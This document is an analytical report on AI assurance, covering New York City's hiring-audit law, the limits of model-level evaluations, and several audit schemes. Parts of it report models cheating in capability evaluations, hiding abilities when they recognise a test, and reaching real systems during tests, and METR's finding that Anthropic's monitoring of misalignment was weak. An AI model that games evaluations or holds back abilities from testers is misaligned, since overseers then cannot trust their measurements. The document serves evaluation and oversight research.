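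Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a larger budget, more staff, and a research and analytics division. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale advises companies to expect more aggressive investigations, including of algorithmic decisions, and to list the hiring tools they use. Law firms have a commercial reason to stress such risks, but the department's larger budget and staff give the warning some support.

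### Metric, coverage or enforcement?

The law's narrow metric, employers' freedom to decide whether it covers them, and poor enforcement probably all contributed to its weak results, but they have different implications for the sociotechnical argument.

The narrow metric directly supports the sociotechnical argument. Even if every employer posted a flawless audit table, applicants would still not know whether the tool picks good employees, what cutoff score the employer uses, or what recruiters do with the scores. Most of the audits use records from real hiring, but those records lose much of their meaning when an auditor combines them across employers and compares every applicant with the median score.

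The city's guidance lets a company that has never used a tool rely on other companies' records for its audit, even if those companies hired for different kinds of jobs. Such an audit provides almost no evidence about the company's own hiring. Some of the other faults, such as random scores, are simply bad measurement, and a defender of model-level tests would reject them too.

Employers' freedom over coverage does not support the argument, and in one respect complicates it. Whether a tool counts depends on how much weight the employer gives it, so of two companies using the same model, one may need an audit and the other not. This definition is sociotechnical because it depends on how the software is used as well as on the software itself. But it also makes coverage very hard to check, because only the employer knows how much weight it gives a score. Several interviewees blamed lobbying by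 vendors and large employers for weakening the definition. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that reduces an applicant's data to a simple score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use.

Poor enforcement has no bearing on what makes a system work, since employers could skip even a perfect test if nobody checked. The city's new resources may help to show how much weak enforcement contributed to the problem, but the ratio itself will be no more informative whatever they show. Enforcement was a large part of the problem if investigations lead many employers to publish audits, but the law's definition was the greater obstacle if most employers can show that their tools fall outside it.

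### The case for a narrow duty

A regulator could respond that a narrow duty is better than a broad one that nobody can verify. If the city had required employers to use hiring tools fairly in all circumstances, they would have written long statements about their commitment to fairness, and no outsider could have shown these to be false. That is the kind of paperwork Power warned about. An impact ratio, by contrast, is a division that anyone can check. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that some audits reported selection rates that did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. They could catch these mistakes only because the law requires specific numbers.

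*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, proposes checking hiring tools against criteria fixed in advance, as financial auditors do with company accounts. Fixed criteria make it harder for an auditor to choose a flattering test after seeing the data. But Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that New York's rules leave auditors to decide much of what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues compared the law to a first pancake, a bad but necessary step towards better ones.

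This is a good defence of narrow duties in general but a weaker one of Local Law 144, because the duty to publish a ratio depends on a judgement by the employer that outsiders can't check. A better law could stay narrow but cover every tool that scores applicants, have employers send their audits to a public register, and require the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off as well as at the median. Each of these duties would be easy to verify, and the last would make the calculation reflect an important part of how the employer uses the tool.

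Even then, the audit would support only a modest statement, such as "this employer's tool selected women at 0.83 times the rate of men last year". Someone would have to study the hiring itself, as in a contextual audit, to find out whether recruiters defer to the tool or why disabled applicants drop out. Such a study costs more and is harder for others to repeat, so a city might reasonably require the ratio from every employer and reserve closer study for those with low ratios or many complaints, along with some chosen at random. The random selection would be needed because a tool that shuts out disabled applicants could have excellent ratios, and its victims might never learn enough to complain.

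## Which claims can be settled by testing the model alone

New York's regulators at least know what a hiring tool is for. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know what people will do with it. The same model may draft a letter to a landlord, check a bank's code and answer a question about chest pain. If vouching for such a model required studying each of its uses, nobody could ever do it. This seriously challenges the fourth step of the sociotechnical argument, that evidence about the model alone cannot be enough for assurance.

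### The case for testing the model

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that general-purpose systems are harder to assess than specialised ones because their uses are broader and less predictable. Safety engineers have traditionally studied a system in its setting, such as a self-driving car on roads with a certain layout and in certain weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" safety, which covers issues that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make a bomb.

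A study of ordinary use would be the wrong method for some of these harms. A health service that offers patients a chatbot needs to know how well it works for most of them. But if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, one capable user among hundreds of millions would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a field study would almost certainly miss that person. Expert testers who push the model as hard as they can are more likely to find out what such a user could get from it.

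The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies and governments partly rely on model tests for highly consequential decisions about release. Before release, there is little or no real use to study, and a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can't take them back. A vetoed Californian bill would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) objects that such an assessment leaves out users and organisations, which help determine what harm a model does. That is true, but a regulator who waited for evidence from users would have it only after the release.

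Giving models the same tests also lets people compare them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives successive models the same kinds of task. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed less than 5% of its hour-long software tasks in late 2023, and by 2025 the best completed more than 40%. This trend would be hard to detect by studying offices, because offices differ in many ways besides the model they use.

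### Is safety a property of a model?

The best-known opponents of this approach, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, it is meaningless to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. Their main reason is that the model lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The malicious content is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to. A developer could make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attackers use the output, such as in email scanners.

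They apply this argument mainly to misuse, and say it applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. They still want testers to attack models, because they think this gives early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They prefer that outsiders lead this work, because a developer that finds its model useful to hackers may have no way to fix the problem and so may prefer not to know.

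Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example is still convincing. An attacker can even divide a job between two models so that neither sees the whole of it. Their biological example is now less convincing. In 2024 they argued that information about pathogens was already online and that the laboratory work was the hard part. AISI has since reported that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting in the laboratory. That finding, which came from testing models, doesn't show that an attack is likely, but it weakens one reason for thinking that models add little to the danger.

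Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to make a model safer by changing the model and sometimes by changing the system or setting around it. This claim is about where to act, whereas the fourth step is about what counts as evidence. For example, testing the model may show that it writes convincing phishing emails, but the best remedy may still be a better email scanner.

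An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute considers where to act against sexual images made or shared without consent. Companies that compile training data are arguably better placed than model developers to remove such images from it, because cleaning a dataset once protects every model trained on it. Model developers are well placed to stop their models from generating new images, though they need help from victims' organisations to define and recognise them. Websites, search engines and payment companies can limit how the images spread. More generally, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI Policy* that policy tends to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and who is best placed to prevent it.

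A model can't determine whether the person in a requested image has consented, just as it can't inspect the attachment to a phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many developers therefore make their models refuse all requests for nude images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. People lose much less if a model won't generate nudes than if it won't write emails, so whether to build a safeguard into a model depends partly on how much legitimate use it would block. A developer can't learn that by testing the model alone.

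### Five claims about a model

People who disagree about model-level tests often have different claims in mind. The table lists five of these claims, roughly in order of how much each depends on a particular use.

| Claim | What a model test can establish | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot do X, even with help | That determined testers failed with the tools, training and budget they had | Grounds for thinking that no user will have much more |
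| It can do X | That it did X at least once | A check that it did not cheat |
| It reliably does X | How often it succeeds on a set of tasks, including when testers repeat them | Evidence that the tasks resemble those in use, and a tolerable error rate |
| It is safe | Whether particular dangers appear under test | A stated use, and evidence about the people and safeguards involved |
| It is beneficial | Whether it has abilities that could help | A comparison with what people would do without it |

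The claim that a model can do X is the easiest to prove, because one genuine success is enough, whoever uses the model later. But testers have to check how the model succeeded, because it can appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or its surroundings. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

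### What a failure shows

It is much harder to prove that a model cannot do something than that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out.

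Sometimes the limit is simply how long an answer can be. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two runs of one model on one mathematics benchmark, with the same prompts and scoring rule. The model scored 0.08% when it could write only eight tokens (short pieces of text) and 93.18% when it could write up to 1,024, because it could then finish its answers. The book calls a change of this size unusual. Here, reading the answers would show that they had been cut off, but the effect of a less drastic limit is easier to overlook.

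McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for such limits in seven difficult benchmarks. They gave models ten to a thousand times the usual token budget and let them submit repeated answers. Scores kept rising well past the usual budget on several benchmarks, including ones for mathematics and cybersecurity. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may understate their abilities more than those of older models. In some conditions the models received feedback on whether each answer was right, which a hacker usually gets by seeing whether an attack has worked but a student in an exam does not.

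AISI reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 5 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. A failure at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with 80 million, three doublings more, would also fail.

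A model's test results also depend on the software around it. A "scaffold" gives a model its tools and organises its work, for instance by making it plan first. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, one model's accuracy varied by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different set of tools, so the way the scaffolds organised the work may not explain the whole gap. This matters little for a claim that a model cannot do a task, because the model might have failed for lack of either a plan or a tool.

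A model may also fail because it is holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it. To counter this, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) proposes training the model on a random half of the test tasks and then testing it on the other half. A model that still fails after training meant to make it succeed is less likely to have been hiding the ability.

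*Safety Cases* (2024) combines many of these precautions in what it calls an inability argument. Testers choose tasks that stand in for steps towards a catastrophe, and show that the model fails them even after being trained on them. They must also show that such training reliably brings out such abilities when they exist, and that the model will stay incapable if it learns or someone modifies it. The conclusion has to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with a lot of computing power.

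An inability argument that meets this standard carries over to real use unusually well. If experts with good tools and a large budget can't get a model to design a pathogen, a novice with few resources won't either. Most projections need testers who resemble the users, but this one needs only testers who are better equipped than any user. That advantage may not last. Attackers get better scaffolds and cheaper computing, so a sound result may be out of date within months.

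The Knight essay criticises AISI and others for starting from what a model can do and working forwards to possible harms, arguing that good governance should start from the harms. It adds that attacking a model can reveal weaknesses but can't guarantee that there are none. That is right, but the same is true of inspecting anything complex. Someone who relies on a claim that a model can't do something should ask how hard the testers tried and how much harder others might try.

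### Easy questions, asked again and again

To say that a model does something *reliably*, testers need to know how often it fails as well as whether it can succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions intended to be easy for people. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

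The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter measure was the chance of answering all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. On that measure the same five averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The researchers estimated the stricter score from the six tries. For each question, they calculated the chance that four tries drawn from the six would all be right. This chance is 1 if all six were right, 1/3 if five were, 1/15 if four were, and 0 otherwise. They multiplied the chances for the four questions in a family to get its score. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times out of six. It has given 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%, but scores only 1/3 for that family.

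The leading models' errors cluster on particular questions. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would answer the same question correctly sixteen times in a row about 61% of the time, and the leading models do much better than that. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries, and at least one of four tries was right for 97.9% of questions. Asking it again would hardly ever have helped, because it failed the same dozen or so questions almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the wrong answers came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only on some tries. A user can catch many of the varying errors by asking several times, but needs another source to catch the constant ones.

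These figures are not error rates for everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final test came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The figures also don't show that people are more consistent than the models. Volunteers answered the original questions correctly 91% of the time, but each answered only once, and the researchers had already dropped questions that too many volunteers got wrong.

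*Humanity's First Exam* is a model-level test, and it supports the defenders' view that better tests can reveal what a headline score hides. It traces 73% of the wrong answers to mistakes in seeing, such as miscounting objects. But it can't determine how reliable a model needs to be, because that depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a chatbot to count the mugs in a photograph can check the answer by looking, but a warehouse that orders stock from a camera's count may not notice a mistake for weeks. The warehouse's boxes may also be easier or harder to count than the mugs.

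### One agent or nine

Whether a model "is safe" depends even more on its use, which can include how an organisation combines several copies of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, with teams of nine. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided up the work, and all nine ran on the same model.

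In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, using 400 synthetic patient records. The researchers then tested the program on 100 other records, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and staying within budget would allow treating only 14 of the 100 patients.

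The teams' programs tended to favour saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who knew how safely a model behaved alone and how its team behaved on one task still could not have predicted how its team would do on the other.

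Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the social psychology term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. They had a language model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents' programs caught about 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams' programs. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points, which could be due to chance. The explanation worked less well for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

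The remedies they tried support the explanation. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or review one another's work did not reliably help. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. This usually brought them back to about the level of a single agent. Duke's hospital did something similar when it assigned particular nurses to watch for sepsis alerts.

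The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers chose tasks on which earlier work had already found a gap. Their measure of safety is one-sided, because a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. They treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one, but a hospital might choose differently. Even so, the results changed greatly while the model stayed the same, as one would expect if the sociotechnical argument is right.

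Developers should also test teams of agents, as Srinivasan and colleagues did outside a hospital, but each test covers a particular arrangement of agents, and a company that changes the manager's instructions has a different arrangement. A safety case likewise covers a system only "in a given operating environment" (*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, 2025), so someone has to describe that environment and check whether the organisation has kept to it.

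### Doing more good than the alternative

A claim that a system is beneficial always involves a comparison. The researchers in the medical chatbot trial needed a control group to discover that the chatbots left people worse off, and no further testing of the models could have replaced that group. The evidence that a risk score helped child-protection teams also came from a comparison, with families for whom the teams did not have the score.

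Testing the model alone can sometimes show that a system won't work. If a translation model produces gibberish in Welsh however anyone prompts it, a Welsh council can reject it without a trial. But a good score isn't enough to show that the system will work for the council, because its human translators may be better still, or its staff may stop checking translations before they go out.

### Which version of the fourth step survives

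The fourth step doesn't hold for all assurance. The claim "This model cannot help anyone make a nerve agent" is assurance, because governments and the public rely on it, and it covers every use of the model. If the testers tried harder than any plausible user could, studying the model in particular offices would add nothing. Somebody would still have to know what the most capable users can get hold of, which isn't a fact about the model. But a government can investigate that once and apply the answer wherever people use the model, until attackers' resources change.

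A narrower version still holds. Given such general knowledge, evidence about the model is enough when a claim would hold whatever users did within stated limits. When how people use a system can make the claim true or false, assurance also needs evidence about that use. This follows from the weak thesis, under which success depends on a purpose and conditions of use, while some of a model's abilities do not. Most claims that a system is safe or beneficial need evidence about use, and so do claims that it is reliable if a buyer's tasks might differ from the test.

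This version also implies that model-level tests will settle less on their own as models improve, because each new ability makes another inability claim false. Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to help with a cyberattack, it has to argue that its safeguards will stop attackers or that defenders will cope, and both arguments depend on what people do.

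## What current assurance schemes cover

If a developer can no longer show that its model is incapable of some harm, it has to make claims about safeguards, staff and users instead. How far an assurance scheme can support those claims depends on its object of assurance, meaning the model, product, single deployment or organisation that the assurance statement is about. When a company calls itself "audited", it may mean that somebody inspected its records, tested one of its models or watched customers use its product, and a buyer can't infer any of these from the others.

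Four recent schemes cover very different things. Six AI companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors. Illinois passed a law that will require large developers to commission audits. Britain's government set out to build a market of trustworthy assessors. Utah is letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments while doctors check its work.

| Scheme | Object of assurance | Who assesses | What counts as evidence | Does anyone look at actual use? |
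|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six companies and their safety controls | An auditor that each company hires | Largely for the company and auditor to settle | Only if the auditor chooses to |
| Illinois law | Large developers of the most capable models | An independent auditor that the developer commissions | Signs that the developer has met its legal duties | Mainly inside the developer |
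| Britain's roadmap | The firms that sell assurance | Whichever firm a client hires | Whatever the client and firm agree | It depends on the contract |
| Utah's pilot | One company's acne service | Physicians | Prescriptions for real patients | Yes |

### Six companies and their auditors

President Trump and technology executives signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it is meant to be morally binding. It has four layers: technical controls on the models, monitoring by an internal team, independent audits, and oversight by the company's board.

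In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed the accord's first deadlines with the government. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

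The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, so an auditor who starts in December may have no standards to assess the controls against. This could be useful if auditors help expose weak standards before anyone adopts them. But an auditor who helps write a standard will later have an interest in finding it adequate.

It is also unclear what the auditors will audit. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", which sounds like testing models. The same statement describes internal controls that should stop models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Whether such controls work depends on staff as well as models. For example, some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests reached real systems because the tests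 were set up incorrectly. An auditor might test whether a model tends to break into other systems, or might check who connects test machines to the internet and how quickly anyone would notice a mistake. Either audit could satisfy the December commitment, but only the second would study how people work.

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that the accord does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the accord's December deadlines confirm her point, since a company can meet them by hiring anyone it calls an external auditor.

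### Developers under state law

State legislators have gone further than the White House in making audits compulsory. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, companies that develop the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

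The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered input on the bill, describes the duties behind the audits in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems from intruders and govern themselves. They must follow it, update it every year and report on new models before deploying them.

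A compliance audit can show that a developer kept its promises, which outsiders otherwise have to take on trust, but not that the promises were good enough. A developer might promise to test every model for help with biological weapons, and then test each one for an afternoon with a small budget. An auditor who checks only that the test took place would approve, even though a model's failure to help under those conditions is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

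The lack of studies of ordinary use is less serious because the law focuses on catastrophe, where one skilled attacker could matter more than millions of ordinary users. But the auditor would still need to study how the developer's own staff work. If a framework includes a team that reviews warnings about dangerous requests, the auditor should find out how many warnings the team receives, how many it reads and what it does next.

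California began by legislating on AI auditors. One new law, SB 813, asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI developers. Another, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. New York City keeps no list of auditors for its hiring law. Virginia's more cautious HB 797 asks a state commission to recommend how to license verification organisations, so legislators there may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

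In the main version of this idea, the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private organisations that compete to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed this approach under the name "regulatory markets". AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that a developer could choose the most lenient certifier. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates the risk stands to lose money.

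Supporters of private auditors can answer that accounting firms take payment from the companies they audit but still have reputations to protect. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. Andersen's collapse gave other auditors a strong reason to be careful, but the case also supports critics of private auditors, because Andersen had a reputation to protect and approved the accounts anyway.

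From a sociotechnical view, insurers have the advantage that they pay for harm that happens in use, so they have a reason to ask who will use a model and how. But they pay only for harm that a court would blame on the policyholder, and only up to the policy's limit. A catastrophe could easily exceed that limit, and insurers have no past catastrophes of this kind to base a premium on.

### A market of assessors

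In September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its plan for the AI assurance industry, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. It counts 524 companies in the British market and values their output at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. Developers and organisations that deploy AI can carry out assurance themselves, but the department wants more of it to come from third parties, which made up a relatively small part of the market.

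The roadmap covers the assessors and leaves them and their clients to decide which models or deployments to examine. A government has good reasons to start with assessors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and sets out the case for making it a profession. A hospital choosing an assessor would find it easier to judge a qualification than the assessor's work.

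The roadmap also presents assurance as a way to increase confidence and encourage firms to buy AI. These aims can conflict with accuracy, because an assessor who finds that a system doesn't work will rightly reduce confidence in it. A growing market for assurance could mean that assessors are catching more faults, or that companies can buy favourable reports cheaply. To tell these apart, the government could count how often assessors reach unfavourable conclusions and how often their clients change something as a result. Keir Starmer's government, which published the roadmap, ended in 2026, so its successor will decide how much of the plan survives.

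A market for outside assessment also needs independent assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organisations that can easily come to depend on money from the companies they evaluate. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every leading AI company to let outside evaluators work inside it. The signatories want each company to have several evaluating organisations, which should control what they publish. They also want AI companies not to own these organisations, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on what they find.

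The letter's scope is unusually broad, covering the models, the companies' working practices and any significant incident in which an AI system harmed people. Embedded evaluators would therefore see how people use a system at least when something goes badly wrong, but they would learn little about failures that cause no significant incident.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds many gaps in the same forum's detailed rules on independence. He argues that the rules' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the rules can't prevent an evaluator from being lenient in the hope of being invited back. In his hypothetical example, a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company to start an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity, and receives a lucrative job offer from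 the company while he is evaluating it.

Rules could deal with the shares and the job offer, for instance by barring evaluators from joining a company for two years after assessing it. The hope of being invited back is harder to remove while the company controls access. A regulator could reduce it by choosing the evaluator or requiring companies to rotate evaluators on a fixed schedule. Either rule might exclude some of the few people experienced enough to do the work.

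### One prescribing service in Utah

Utah's pilot has the narrowest scope of the four. Since October 2026, the state has let Nolla Health's AI system issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), by Becker's Hospital Review, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

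This is much closer to evidence about use than a benchmark is, because the patients are real and have their own reasons for describing their skin well or badly. It also limits harm while evidence accumulates, because the system starts with a mild condition and a doctor must approve every treatment in the first stage.

Suppose the physician finds no mistakes in 100 patients' prescriptions. If the system made a mistake in 3% of prescriptions, there would still be about a 5% chance of getting 100 correct in a row (0.97¹⁰⁰). Finding no mistakes in 100 patients therefore makes an error rate much above 3% unlikely, but not one of 1% or 2%. After 500 patients without a mistake, that 3% figure falls to about 0.6%.

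A 3% error rate might be tolerable for a list of mild creams while a doctor still reviews every decision soon afterwards, but it would be alarming for blood thinners. A regulator who relaxed the checks just because the system had reached 100 patients would be ignoring what the physicians had found. The sensible rule is to relax them only if the number of mistakes stays below a limit set in advance.

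The weekly sample mostly protects against large changes. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the chance of seeing at least one mistake in a given week would be about 18%. If the error rate suddenly rose to 20%, the physician would almost certainly see a mistake within a week.

These calculations assume that the physician can recognise a mistake. A physician who reads a record of the conversation knows only what the patient told the system. Some acne treatments are unsuitable during pregnancy, and if the system didn't ask about pregnancy, the record might still look reasonable. Physicians could occasionally interview patients themselves to find out what the system missed. To learn whether the service leaves patients better off, researchers would need to compare its users with similar patients who saw a doctor or bought a treatment at a pharmacy.

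### How an assurance case works

An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence in one structured argument. It divides a main claim into supporting claims, gives evidence for each, and states the conditions under which the argument holds. A safety case, such as Waymo's, is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety.

Suppose a company wants to argue that adults with mild acne can safely get a cream from its AI system before a doctor has seen the prescription. An outline of its case might look like this:

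| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| With complete information, the system chooses a suitable cream | Its answers to 1,000 written cases, marked by dermatologists | Written cases that are easier than real ones |
| In real consultations, the system gets the information it needs | Recorded consultations, with doctors interviewing some of the same patients again | Patients who leave out a pregnancy or another medicine |
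| If a patient reacts badly, staff notice and act | Follow-up records, including how long staff took to reply | Patients who stop using the cream and never report why |
| The system in use is the one the company tested | Records of every update | An update that changes the questions the system asks |

The first claim needs only a model-level test. The claim about real consultations is about use, and a company that omitted it could badly overstate how well the system works. For example, a system might choose correctly 98% of the time with complete information, but get complete information in only 90% of consultations and choose correctly in 70% of the rest. It would then be right 95.2% of the time overall (0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70%), so its error rate in use would be 4.8%, more than double the 2% in the written test.

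The layout makes such an omission easier to spot, because a critic can check whether each claim follows from the evidence below it, but it doesn't ensure that the argument is sound. The company usually writes its own case, and people who set out to show that something is safe may stop looking for reasons why it isn't, so the case needs a reader who tries to refute it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had widely assumed that it was safe anyway, and had missed serious dangers that a careful search would have found.

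### The right answer for the wrong reasons

In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend.

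METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR agreed with Anthropic, but that verdict alone leaves out most of what the review found. A claim supported by several independent arguments can still hold if one fails, but METR's agreement rested largely on a single argument, that the models could not do enough damage. That argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so the conclusion could become false even if Anthropic's safeguards got no worse.

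The review also supports looking at practices inside a company. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. More thorough testing of the model would not have shown this, because monitoring depends on what people and software do when a model misbehaves. Anyone relying on the published report alone would have had too much confidence in the monitoring, and readers still have to take METR's word about the withheld examples.

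METR's review covered one claim about catastrophic harm. It did not examine how well Anthropic's models serve hospitals, schools or other customers, and did not need to. A hospital that cited METR's agreement as a reason to trust a model with sepsis alerts would be using it as evidence for something METR had not assessed.

### A framework that starts with interviews

Kim and colleagues' third-party framework covers one AI system in one organisation, from the decision to build it to its everyday use. The assessor interviews the people involved and collects data, code and test results. The assessor then uses a rubric to rate the process and the outcome at each stage as "lagging", "basic", "intermediate" or "industry-leading".

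One item in the rubric covers whether the system fits into existing work. A team gets the lowest rating for process if it has not considered how people do the task today, and the lowest rating for outcome if the current way is better than the system in every relevant respect. The assessor combines the ratings into one of four overall grades. The lowest grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, and the others range from failing to meet basic expectations to following best practice.

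In the first of two trials, the researchers interviewed four people about the document-tagging tool at a private firm. They learned that managers had pushed for the tool to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The designers had not properly consulted its intended users, and one designer said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The tool was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it.

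The second trial covered the public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, which was still in testing. Seven people took part, including three end users. One wanted to know how the tool would affect people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The project had gone through three teams of developers, and some of the knowledge behind early decisions was lost when the people who made them left.

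Interviews revealed that nobody wanted the tagging tool, which a test of its accuracy could not have done. Interviews can also save money if they are done early enough. Kim and colleagues recommend that organisations with limited resources start with the decision about whether to build the system at all.

The trials tested only half of the framework. The researchers did not collect data, performance figures or documents from either system, so they had accounts of the process but no independent evidence about outcomes. An assessor with so little access would probably have to give the lowest of the four grades. The researchers also interviewed nobody affected by the housing tool. The tagging tool had already been abandoned, and people who know that a project failed may remember its early problems more clearly than they saw them at the time.

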